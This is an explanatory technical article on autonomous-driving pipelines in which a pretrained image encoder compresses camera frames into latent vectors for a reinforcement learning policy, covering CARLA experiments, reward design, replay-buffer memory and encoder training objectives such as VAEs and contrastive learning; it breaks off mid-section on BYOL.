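# Perception-then-control pipelines in autonomous driving: camera images compressed into vectors for a reinforcement learning policy

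## What is a perception-then-control pipeline?

A self-driving car has to turn camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. A perception-then-control pipeline divides that work between two neural networks. The first, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called the latent vector. The second, the policy, takes this vector as input instead of the image and picks a driving action. Researchers often train the encoder first, on a task other than driving, and then train the policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Most of this training happens in simulators because the car crashes often while the policy is learning.

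Working from the latent vector instead of the image gives the policy a much smaller problem to solve, but the policy can never recover anything the encoder leaves out. If a pedestrian at the kerb makes no difference to the latent vector, the car will drive as though the kerb were empty, however long the policy trains.

A neural network can be thought of as a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times, in whichever direction lowers a measured error called the loss.

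### From a picture to a vector

A camera frame is a block of numbers. According to *Cameras and sensors*, part of the documentation for the widely used driving simulator CARLA, each image arrives as an array of bytes. Each pixel has a blue, a green and a red value, each from 0 to 255, plus a fourth channel that a driving system can drop. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours therefore contains 49,152 numbers. Almost none of them means anything alone. A value of 140 might belong to shaded tarmac or to the side of a grey van, and if the camera moves a few centimetres, thousands of values change while the driving situation stays the same.

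The encoder maps the block of image data to a vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers. The vector is called "latent", meaning hidden, because nobody decides in advance what each entry will represent, such as the distance to the kerb. Training determines this, and each entry usually mixes several properties of the scene. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) argues that a small vector can push the system to concentrate on the relevant parts of the signal. Whether it does depends on the task used to train the encoder.

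*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and finds that researchers frequently shrink the camera image before passing it to the policy. One system reduces a 160×80 colour frame (38,400 numbers) to 64 numbers, then appends the car's current steering, throttle and brake values. Another uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a small random code and rebuild the image from it, and adds the car's speed, orientation and distance from the lane centre. The policy therefore often receives a compressed version of the image, called a latent vector, along with a few direct measurements.

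### Actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes driving as a loop. At each step the car is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$ (steer slightly left, say), the world moves on, and a formula written by the engineer pays out a reward $r$, which might be +1 for a step spent in the correct lane. The policy's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the quantity that matters is the discounted return:

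$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. As a rule of thumb, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ gives a horizon of about $T$ steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds, which is too short for the controller to gain from braking early for a distant junction.

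Two families of reinforcement learning algorithm dominate. Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The car takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs no separate policy network. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. Because Q-learning compares actions with one another, it suits a small set of actions. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which directly outputs an action or probabilities over actions, and a critic, which estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from state $s$. Training uses the advantage, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. If the advantage is positive, the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and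 training makes the action more likely; if it is negative, training makes the action less likely. Actor-critic methods handle continuous steering easily. Q-learning can diverge when a neural network approximates the true values. Methods that adjust the policy directly have noisy updates, which the critic helps to reduce, and can be slow.

Both families are model-free, meaning they learn from experience without first building a model of how the world responds. Over 80% of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use model-free methods.

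These algorithms also have to explore. A car that always takes the action it currently rates highest never learns whether another action was better, so training mixes in random actions, usually many at the start and few at the end.

### CARLA

Most of the experiments on these pipelines ran in CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator of urban driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, and described it in *CARLA* (2017). A server computes the physics and renders the streets, while the researcher's program sends it steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The test is closed loop, meaning that the car's actions determine what its camera records next, so a small early error can lead the car into views it has rarely seen.

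CARLA also supplies information that no real car could obtain. It gives the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the share of the car's footprint that overlaps the opposite lane or the pavement, and a semantic segmentation of the camera image, which labels every pixel with its true class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. An encoder can learn from millions of these pixels without human labelling, and a reward formula can use the car's true position.

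The first version of CARLA had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. CARLA's release list runs to version 0.9.16 (September 2025) and includes version 0.10.0 (December 2024), which moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5. Images can look quite different from one version to another, and "tested in CARLA" could refer to any of them.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the new simulator to compare three ways of driving: a modular pipeline with hand-written rules, a network that imitated 14 hours of human driving, and a network trained directly from pixels by an actor-critic method. On the hardest task, reaching a destination among moving cars and pedestrians in the training town, the modular pipeline succeeded in 77% of episodes, imitation in 83% and reinforcement learning in 7%. Even with a single turn and no traffic, reinforcement learning succeeded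 in 34%. It had trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving. They attributed the gap partly to the visual complexity of the streets and partly to the time needed to tune the algorithm in a slow simulator, and they noted that 10 million steps is little for the field. These results come from one 2017 algorithm with little training and don't show the limits of reinforcement learning, but they gave researchers a good reason to look for a smaller input.

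### One frame through one system

*Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Steering Angle Prediction* (Khan, Schön and Wenzel, 2019) describes a very simple version of the pipeline. The car drives in the CARLA simulator with one forward-facing camera, and the policy controls only the steering.

The encoder takes a frame of 128×128 pixels in three colours and passes it through six convolutions. Each convolution slides many small filters, here 4×4, over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum at every position, and these sums form a new image, called a channel. The first five convolutions move the filters two pixels at a time, so each halves the image's height and width.

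| Stage | Channels × height × width | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | 3 × 128 × 128 | 49,152 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 × 64 × 64 | 131,072 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Convolution 3 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 4 | 256 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 |
| Convolution 5 | 512 × 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 6 (latent vector) | 64 × 1 × 1 | 64 |

The count of numbers first rises and then falls between the frame and the vector, and the last step reduces 8,192 numbers to 64. The frame contains 768 times as many numbers as the vector. The final filter covers its whole 4×4 input, so each of the 64 numbers can depend on the entire image.

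Training has two phases. In the first, the car makes random driving decisions in CARLA while the simulator records each image with its segmentation. Khan and colleagues chose random driving because the policy would also drive at random early in its own training, so the encoder would learn from similar views. They then attached a decoder, a mirror image of the encoder that expands the 64 numbers back to 128×128 pixels with 13 channels, one for each class. The decoder has no side connections to the encoder's earlier layers, so all its information about the scene must come through the 64 numbers.

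The loss for pixel $i$ is a weighted cross-entropy (the paper prints it without the minus sign that minimisation requires):

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{13} w_j \, t_{i,j} \log p_{i,j}$$

Here $p_{i,j}$ is the probability that the decoder gives to class $j$, and $t_{i,j}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, so only the term for the true class remains. A pixel adds about 0.1 times its weight to the loss if its true class gets probability 0.9, and 2.3 times its weight if its true class gets 0.1. The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to how often the class occurs in the data, so every class has the same total weight over the data set, whether it fills a third of the pixels or a thousandth. Without this weighting, the decoder could reach a low loss by classifying road and buildings correctly, even if it misclassified pedestrians.

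Training the decoder to predict classes instead of rebuilding colours should spare the policy from learning each kind of weather separately, because a wet street at sunset and a dry one at noon look different but have the same labels. That is a sensible expectation, but Khan and colleagues did not test it by driving in weather missing from the encoder's training data. They also argued that the labels locate traffic lights, whose status the system can then read off. This is harder to accept, because the 13 labels in CARLA's documentation include traffic signs but nothing for the colour of a light, the policy receives only the vector, and the loss does not reward the encoder for keeping red apart from green.

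In the second phase, the decoder is no longer used, the encoder's weights stay fixed, and the 64 numbers go to the control network. This network has layers of 64, 100, 50, 25, 15, 8 and 3 units. It has about 13,400 weights, compared with roughly 3.3 million in the encoder. Its three outputs are Q-values for the steering commands −0.4, 0 and 0.4, on a scale where −1 and 1 are full lock. The car follows the command with the highest Q-value, the simulator advances, and a new frame arrives.

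The reward simplifies to

$$r_t = 1 - 6l^2 - 24d^2$$

where $l$ is the fraction of the car outside its lane and $d$ the fraction off the road. A car that keeps to its lane earns +1 per step. With a tenth of its body over the line it still earns 0.94, with half over the line −0.5, and when it is entirely in the other lane, or half off the road, −5. An episode ends at a crash, when more than half the car is off the road, or after 500 steps. The discount factor is 0.999, so even the 500th reward keeps about 61% of its value and a perfect episode is worth about 394.

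Two standard techniques keep the Q-learning stable. First, the system stores its last 7,500 experiences, the equivalent of 15 full episodes, and at every step updates the control network on a random batch of 512 of them, so that the network does not overfit to the current stretch of road. Second, the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ comes from a separate copy of the network, which the system refreshes only every 256 steps so that the target does not shift with every update. The chance of a random action starts at 0.9 and falls below 0.05 after 100,000 steps.

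The car learned to take a right-hand turn with no human steering data, but its steering was jerky, and after the turn it spent most of its time in the wrong lane. Khan and colleagues attribute the jerky steering to the car having only three steering values to switch between. They attribute the poor lane-keeping to exploration that focused mostly on the turn. The Q-values also changed sharply between nearly identical situations.

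The car did badly on left turns with a barrier on the outside. The proposed explanation begins with early training, when the random commands average out to driving straight ahead. At a right-hand bend, a car that goes straight drifts across the opposite lane before it hits the barrier, so the reward falls gradually from +1 to −5. At a left-hand bend, it stays in its lane until it hits the barrier on its own side, and the reward drops from +1 to −5 between one frame and the next. Those two frames have almost the same latent vector, and a network that gives similar inputs similar scores cannot easily learn such a sudden drop. The fault lies mainly in the reward, and a better encoder would not obviously fix it.

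The paper shows that a car can learn to make a turn from 64 numbers. It provides videos but no success rates, so readers can't judge how good the driving was overall. It also gives no accuracy figure for the segmentation, so they can't tell how much of the clumsy driving was due to the encoder. Because the paper doesn't compare this policy with one trained directly on images, it doesn't show whether using the 64 numbers made learning faster or the driving better.

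Some outside evidence loosely supports this diagnosis of the jerks. OpenDILab's *Latent Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit, describes the same two phases, with a variational autoencoder that compresses a bird's-eye view of the scene to 128 numbers. Its Q-learning agent picks from 100 combinations of ten steering and ten throttle values, and it turns smoothly. The toolkit's other agent, an actor-critic with fully continuous steering, swung between −1 and 0.8 with the throttle stuck at 0.9, although the car still drove well. A finer set of actions may therefore help, but continuous steering is not enough on its own to make the steering smooth.

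### Two other ways to divide the work

In a conventional driving stack, the perception module outputs things that engineers can name: vehicles and pedestrians with their positions and speeds, the lane boundaries, and the colour of the traffic light. A planner works out a path from this list, and a controller follows it. The modular pipeline in the 2017 CARLA comparison was a simple example, with a segmentation network, a planner with five rule-based states (one of them an emergency stop) and a standard feedback controller. An engineer can look at the list when trying to work out why such a car braked. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), criticises the interfaces between modules as brittle: perception teams optimise detection scores that may have little to do with planning, and the hand-over discards information that the sensors captured.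 The opposite approach trains one network from camera to steering or to a planned path, so that driving errors adjust every weight, including those closest to the image.

The pipeline of Khan and colleagues falls between the modular stack and the single network. Like the modular stack, it trains perception on a separate objective, and the complaint about detection scores also applies to a segmentation loss. It also passes along numbers that engineers cannot interpret, as the single network does. Many systems called "end-to-end" keep structured intermediate stages, so the term alone does not settle how to classify this pipeline. Guan and colleagues consider such systems end-to-end because their representations and training objectives are tied together around the final driving behaviour. Freezing the encoder, so that its weights no longer change while the policy trains, removes that tie.

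Some recent driving systems still separate perception from control, though their networks are much larger than those of 2019. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) divide their network into a perception part and a planning part, and they consider reinforcement learning directly from pixels prohibitively inefficient at the size of current models. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a large model that takes in images and text and has learned to drive by imitating about 3.1 million recorded samples. They freeze its vision encoder and language model because they lack the computing power to train everything, then use an actor-critic method to train a policy on the resulting features to correct the model's planned path and speed. Unlike Khan's encoder, theirs had already been trained on driving data. Training the policy took 100 million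 simulator samples over about six days. On a CARLA benchmark of routes one to two kilometres long, the share of routes the car finished successfully rose from 0 to 25%, and the average share of a route it covered rose from 21% to 47%.

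## Why train the encoder before the policy?

An encoder gets more feedback from labelled images than from reinforcement learning. In the pipeline of Khan and colleagues, each 128×128 frame has 16,384 labelled pixels, and the error at each pixel shows how to adjust the encoder's weights. Reinforcement learning gives only one reward per step, which scores the car's whole situation without indicating which part of the image mattered.

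### A weak training signal

The reward also tends to arrive late. A car that fails to brake for a junction is penalised only when it crashes, perhaps 20 steps after the mistake if it acts ten times a second. An actor-critic method uses the critic to link the penalty to earlier actions, but the critic's estimates start out close to random, so two of the three terms in the advantage are unreliable early in training. If the encoder is also trained on this signal, the network must learn its visual features and its driving behaviour at the same time from the same noisy values.

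Training an encoder from reward alone gets harder as the encoder grows. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, trained a car to drive through CARLA's towns with a single front camera and won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge. They found that the state of a distant American traffic light was invisible in the 84×84 images common in reinforcement learning, so they used 288×288 colour images, which they processed with ResNet-18. This standard image-recognition network is small for its field, but its convolutional layers have about 140 times as many weights as those of the network that first learned Atari games from pixels. Their intuition was that "the RL signal is too weak to train the whole network", and their attempts to train it from reward alone failed. They instead trained the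 encoder on labelled CARLA images, froze it, and used the reward to train only the layers after it.

Video games provide a cleaner test of the weak-signal argument. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on a laser-tag game set in a 3D maze. Opponents often appear on screen, but an untrained agent almost never hits one, so the reward is nearly always zero. An agent whose encoder learned only from reward stayed at an average score of zero. A second agent's encoder learned, without any reward, to match each frame with one from shortly afterwards. This agent learned to score because its encoder was learning what opponents look like long before the first hit.

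How far this applies to driving depends on how often the reward gives useful feedback. Khan and colleagues reward the car at every step for staying in its lane, so feedback on lane keeping is frequent. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is closer to the laser-tag case, because it happens rarely and affects the reward only when something goes wrong. Where rewards were frequent, Stooke and colleagues often found little difference between the two ways of training, and in three of the eight Atari games they tried, the encoder trained by reward did better.

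### Fewer weights and steadier inputs

Once the encoder is trained and fixed, fewer parameters have to be learned from the reward. In Khan's system, only the control network remains, and it is about 250 times smaller than the encoder. Prakash, Horton and colleagues (2019), in *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit in a simulator of a toy car on a track. A person drove the car to collect 5,000 images, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress them. An actor-critic agent then learned to drive from the compressed images. After 150 episodes, its reward was about 2,500 per episode, compared with about 400 for an agent learning from the raw images. Having a person collect the images also avoided the crashes that a half-trained policy would have caused, which would matter more on a real vehicle.

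Prakash and colleagues add that the agent learning from raw images will generally catch up, or even overtake, if it trains for long enough, so in their account the main gain from training the encoder first is speed. They also tried encoders of three sizes. The smallest, with 38,000 weights, produced visibly poorer reconstructions, and its policy needed 40 to 50 episodes to pass a reward of 2,000, compared with 20 to 30 for the two larger ones.

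A short vector keeps the policy small, but some frozen encoders output long ones. Toromanoff's encoder outputs 8,192 numbers, which feed a layer of 1,024 units. That layer has about 8.4 million weights, all trained by reward. Reward can therefore train millions of weights on top of good features, so the number of weights can't fully explain why training the encoder first helps.

Another reason is stability. When encoder and policy train together, every update changes the vector that a given frame produces. Suppose the policy has learned to steer left when the twelfth entry is high. If the encoder's next updates change what makes that entry high, the policy's rule becomes wrong. Reinforcement learning already has moving training targets, which Khan and colleagues steadied by calculating them with a separate copy of the control network. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous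 control with deep reinforcement learning*, found that learning went very badly in many tasks without such a copy. Freezing the encoder does not stop the critic's targets from moving, but it does keep each frame's vector the same. None of these driving experiments separates this benefit from that of having fewer weights to train.

Another argument for freezing the encoder is that it then cannot overfit to the task at hand and so stays useful for new ones. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022) makes this argument in a study of simulated robots. The evidence is mixed for planners that learn from recorded driving without reinforcement learning. In *FROST-Drive* (2026), a frozen encoder taken from a very large vision-language model beat one fine-tuned on the driving data, whereas in *ForeDrive* (2026), the variants that did not use planning errors to train the encoder scored lowest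 on planning.

### Memory and computing time

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including Khan's, learn from a replay buffer, which stores past experience as transitions. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The buffer commonly holds a million transitions, and images take up nearly all of its memory. A pixel value takes one byte, but the numbers in a latent vector are fractions and usually take four each. Each transition's next state is the first state of the following transition, so the buffer needs to store each frame only once.

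| What the buffer stores for each step | Bytes per step | One million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 84×84 grey image | 7,056 | 7.1 GB |
| 288×288 colour image | 248,832 | 249 GB |
| Toromanoff's 8,192 features | 32,768 | 33 GB |
| Khan's 64-number latent vector | 256 | 0.26 GB |

Toromanoff and colleagues give rounder figures of 6 GB for the small images and 210 GB for the large ones, which they call impractical. They estimate that storing features reduces memory use about 20-fold. The arithmetic above gives an 8-fold reduction if the buffer stores each frame once, and a 30-fold reduction if it stores the full four-frame stack that their encoder takes as input. They used buffers of 90,000 and 450,000 transitions. At four bytes per number, the features for these buffers take about 3 GB and 15 GB, while single frames would have taken 22 GB and 112 GB.

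Storing vectors instead of images in the replay buffer saves memory, but it requires a frozen encoder. If the encoder's weights change after a vector is stored, that vector no longer matches what the encoder would output for the same frame, and the policy learns from stale inputs. Storing images avoids this problem because the system can re-encode each one when sampling it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, turned the trade into a formula. A buffer with room for $C$ images has room for

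$$\hat{C} = \left\lfloor C \cdot \frac{P}{4NKL} \right\rfloor$$

transitions once it stores vectors. Here $P$ is the number of pixel values in an image, $L$ is the length of the vector, 4 is the number of bytes per entry, and $N$ is the number of separate encoders (one for Q-learning, two if the actor and critic each have their own). For Khan's encoder, with $N = K = 1$, the ratio is 49,152 / 256, so 192 vectors fit in the space of one image.

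The remaining term, $K$, accounts for augmentation, which many systems use to get more out of their training data by randomly shifting or otherwise altering each image every time it comes out of the buffer. This is impossible when only the vector is stored, so Chen and colleagues encode $K$ altered versions of each image in advance and store them all. They found that four were usually enough. For features as large as Toromanoff's, that would cut the gain from 7.6 times to 1.9. Stooke and colleagues found a method that needs less storage for encoders whose output keeps a grid layout like that of the image: they shift the stored features by a fraction of a grid cell. This method doesn't work for a list of 64 numbers with no spatial layout.

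Chen and colleagues tested eight Atari games with the replay buffer limited to 0.07 GB. Switching from storing images to storing vectors partway through training raised the average score after 500,000 steps in seven of the games, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They had trained the encoders on reward before freezing them, so the result supports storing vectors but is not evidence for training the encoder on another task.

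Some algorithms, such as the actor-critic method proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keep no long-term buffer. PPO collects a batch of fresh experience, learns from it and discards it, but must hold the batch in memory while it learns. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a policy to tune a camera-based motion tracker, gives this memory use as one reason for freezing the encoder. *MindDrive* (2025), which fine-tunes a large driving model in CARLA, likewise replaces the images from several cameras with the vision encoder's output.

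Freezing the encoder also saves computing time. The encoder still has to process each new frame once, but training no longer has to compute updates to its weights. Toromanoff and colleagues report that training the full ResNet-18 from reward took three times as long as their two-stage method, even counting the time spent training the encoder. One run of 20 million steps with the frozen encoder took more than a week on a single graphics card, so the difference limited which experiments they could run.

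### A real car on 250 metres of road

The best-known test of these ideas outside a simulator is in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes its system as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to drive a real car. The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle, with one forward-facing camera on the roof. It had to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road, with a safety driver ready to take over. All the learning ran on a computer in the car.

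The policy received the camera image, or a compressed version of it, together with the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed, so the total reward grew with the distance driven before the episode ended. An episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h. This reward needs no map or measurement of the car's position in the lane.

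The algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap and colleagues had introduced for continuous actions. Q-learning would have to search the whole range of steering for the best action at every step, which is slow, so DDPG trains an actor to output that action directly:

1. The actor $\mu$ takes the state $s$ and outputs an action $\mu(s)$. The system adds random noise so that the car also tries nearby actions.
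2. The car drives for one step, and the system stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in the replay buffer.
3. The system draws a batch of stored steps and calculates a target for each, $y = r + \gamma Q(s', \mu(s'))$. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared gap $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. At the end of an episode the target is the last reward alone.
4. It then adjusts the actor. The critic's estimate varies smoothly with the action, so calculus gives the direction in which a small change of steering would raise it, and the chain rule converts that into a change of the actor's weights $\theta$:

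$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_i)} \, \nabla_\theta \mu(s_i)$$

In the original algorithm, slowly changing copies of both networks calculate the targets in step 3. Kendall and colleagues also sampled the time steps with the largest critic error more often. They ran steps 3 and 4 between episodes, while the safety driver moved the car back to the centre of the lane. The 250 updates, on batches of 64, took about 25 seconds. The noise in step 1 changed gradually, so the car held an experimental swerve for a moment. They had to tune the noise carefully, because noisier driving explores more but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

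"Learning to Drive in a Day" compared a policy whose convolutional layers learned from the driving reward with one that learned from images compressed by a VAE. As baselines, it included random actions and driving straight at a constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement | Disengagements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
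| Straight ahead, constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| DDPG from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| DDPG from the VAE | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | not applicable | 0 |

After 15 minutes of training with the VAE, the car drove the whole 250-metre road without a disengagement, meaning the safety driver never took over. It had covered less than 200 metres in training, so at least the last 50 metres were new to it.

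This demonstration is striking but is weak evidence for separate training. The table reports each model's best run on one short road, and DDPG's results vary greatly between runs. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained it from pixels on a car-racing game, the best of five runs scored 1,876 and the average was −402. Luck could therefore explain a fair amount of the gap between 11 and 35 episodes. The VAE also showed little advantage in the simulator that Kendall and colleagues had built for tuning, where the policy learned to follow a lane from raw images within ten episodes. They attribute the VAE's larger benefit on the real road to its greater visual complexity, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

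The encoder's training was also only loosely separated from the policy's. The paper first describes the VAE as trained online from five episodes of random driving, and later as trained online together with the policy. Either way, it learned during the experiment, on the same road. The comparison does not fit the argument about millions of weights either. The four convolutional layers have only about 7,400 weights in total for a colour image, a few hundred times fewer than Khan's encoder, so the size of the network does not explain why learning from pixels was slower here.

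Kendall and colleagues pointed out that as the car improves, the safety driver intervenes less often, so the reward signal gets weaker just as the remaining mistakes become harder to find. They thought better compression would help, and suggested training the image encoder in advance on ordinary dashcam footage. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (2026) similarly trains an encoder on unlabelled road videos and then freezes it, although its planner learns without reinforcement learning. Kendall and colleagues also doubted that compression alone would be enough, and argued that the reward should determine which parts of the image matter.

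In a later experiment on a real vehicle, *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) trained the encoder and the policy in fully separate stages. It trained the encoder on recordings of a different robot driving slowly outdoors, then froze it and trained the policy to race a one-tenth-scale car around indoor and outdoor courses. The car's own computer ran the encoder and sent only the features over a wireless link, at under 100 kB per second, to a workstation that updated the policy. On a tight indoor course, the median time of the last five laps was 13.3 seconds, against 20.0 seconds for a version that learned from pixels without pretraining. A person driving through the car's camera took 14.4 seconds. The version without pretraining also used a different learning algorithm, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap. On a simulated dirt track, the gap nearly vanished, at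 18.1 seconds against 18.4, much as the VAE's advantage had in Kendall's simulator.

Stachowicz and colleagues also tried an encoder trained to classify everyday photographs. With it, the car finished its first lap sooner than any other version, in 50 seconds, but its median lap time was 29.7 seconds, slower than with no advance training. Their own encoder was trained on a navigation task with nearly the same reward as the racing. They concluded that fast driving requires features, such as depth and obstacles, that an encoder does not learn from classifying photos.

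## What should the encoder be trained to do?

Stachowicz and colleagues showed with a racing car that the task an encoder is first trained on affects how well the policy can later drive. An encoder trained separately from the policy keeps whatever information lowers its own loss. Most separately trained driving encoders are trained to do one of four things: rebuild the image, predict labels, match two views of the same scene, or copy the features of a larger vision model.

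### Rebuilding the image

A VAE outputs two numbers for each entry of the latent vector, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. During training it draws the entry at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image $x$ from the drawn values $z$. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

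The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, added up over all pixels. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves $q(z \mid x)$ lie from a fixed reference $p(z)$, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For that reference it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

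An entry that has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the second term, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. An entry with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ conveys a precise value and adds about 3.8. The encoder therefore learns to use an entry only where doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the second term. The β-VAE variant multiplies the second term by a factor $\beta$. Kargar and Kyrki (2021) explain in *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* that a larger $\beta$ encourages each entry to track a separate property of the scene but makes reconstructions poorer.

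The reconstruction term weights every pixel equally, so large areas count for more than small ones. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 60 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128×128 frame and differs from the background by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the pedestrian out adds 60 × 0.3² = 5.4 to the loss. A brightness error of 0.03 across 6,000 pixels of sky adds the same amount.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, avoided encoding sky and shadows by giving the VAE a simplified picture of the scene from above, with the road in grey, the route in blue, and other vehicles as green boxes with their earlier positions in fading shades. They trained the VAE on 50,000 of these 64×64 pictures to compress each into 64 numbers, then froze its weights while training a policy with reinforcement learning in CARLA. With the best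 of three algorithms, the car got through a busy roundabout to its goal in 58% of 50 test runs. Almost all the failures were collisions with the vehicle in front. Only the fading showed how fast that vehicle was moving, and it had almost disappeared for some vehicles in the VAE's reconstructions.

### Predicting labels, or what happens next

A segmentation loss such as that of Khan and colleagues rewards the encoder for keeping object classes but not colours or textures. Engineers can set the loss's class weights to control how much a pedestrian's few pixels count. Toromanoff and colleagues also trained their encoder to predict affordances, which are quantities that matter directly for driving, such as the state of a traffic light. CARLA supplies these labels, but people have to produce most of them for real video.

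Kargar and Kyrki asked whether a VAE's latent vector improves if it must also support predictions. Their encoder compressed an 11-channel bird's-eye-view image, showing the road, the route, the traffic-light colours and the present and past positions of vehicles, to 20 numbers. One decoder reconstructed the scene, a second predicted the car's own path over the next two seconds, and a third predicted the paths of other vehicles. About 200,000 frames of driving by CARLA's autopilot provided the targets without manual labelling. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy with Q-learning.

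With an encoder trained only to rebuild the scene, the policy could not complete the test roundabout or five-way junction. Adding the car's own path to the encoder's training helped, adding other vehicles' paths helped more, and adding both helped most. In a separate test, a conventional controller steered and the policy controlled only the speed. With 100 vehicles in the town, the full system reached the far side of the roundabout in 80% of runs, against 52% with the encoder that only rebuilt the scene. At the junction, it ran red lights in 21% of runs, against 38%. The full system also received a hazard signal, a single number that compares the planned route with the predicted paths of other vehicles, so part of the gap may come from that signal and not from the better vector.

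*InDRiVE* (2025) describes an encoder that learns entirely through prediction. In CARLA, the system trains a world model, a network that predicts how the latent vector will change after each action. At this stage it receives no driving reward and explores by seeking situations where its predictions disagree with one another. The world model then stays frozen while reinforcement learning trains the policy. On four kinds of route, the car succeeded in 65–86% of runs in a familiar town and 65–82% in a new one. With another curiosity-driven exploration method, it succeeded in 57–69% of runs in the familiar town and 45–55% in the new one. Both methods explore without a driving reward, so the comparison tests how the car gathers experience, not whether prediction beats reconstruction.

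### Matching two views of the same clip

An encoder can also learn from unlabelled video by matching two altered versions of the same short clip, for example two different crops. The loss rewards the encoder for giving both versions similar vectors. Mohammed, Argun and colleagues (2024) trained encoders in several such ways for use in CARLA in *An Examination of Offline-Trained Encoders in Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

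Contrastive methods, such as Momentum Contrast (MoCo), also push apart the vectors of different clips. With a single match per clip, their usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q, k^+)/\alpha)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q, k)/\alpha)}$$

Here $q$ and $k^+$ are the vectors of two versions of the same clip, and the sum covers $k^+$ and the vectors of many other clips. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way. Mohammed and colleagues set the temperature $\alpha$ to 0.1. If $q$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $k^+$ and 0.5 to each of ten other clips, the loss is 0.17. If one of those ten shows a very similar street and has a similarity of 0.85, the loss rises to 0.57, and training pushes the vectors of the two streets apart even though a driver would treat the streets alike.

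Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL) does without other clips. Its loss is the squared distance between two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta,\xi} = \lVert \bar{q}_\theta(z_\theta) - \bar{z}'_\xi \rVert^2$$

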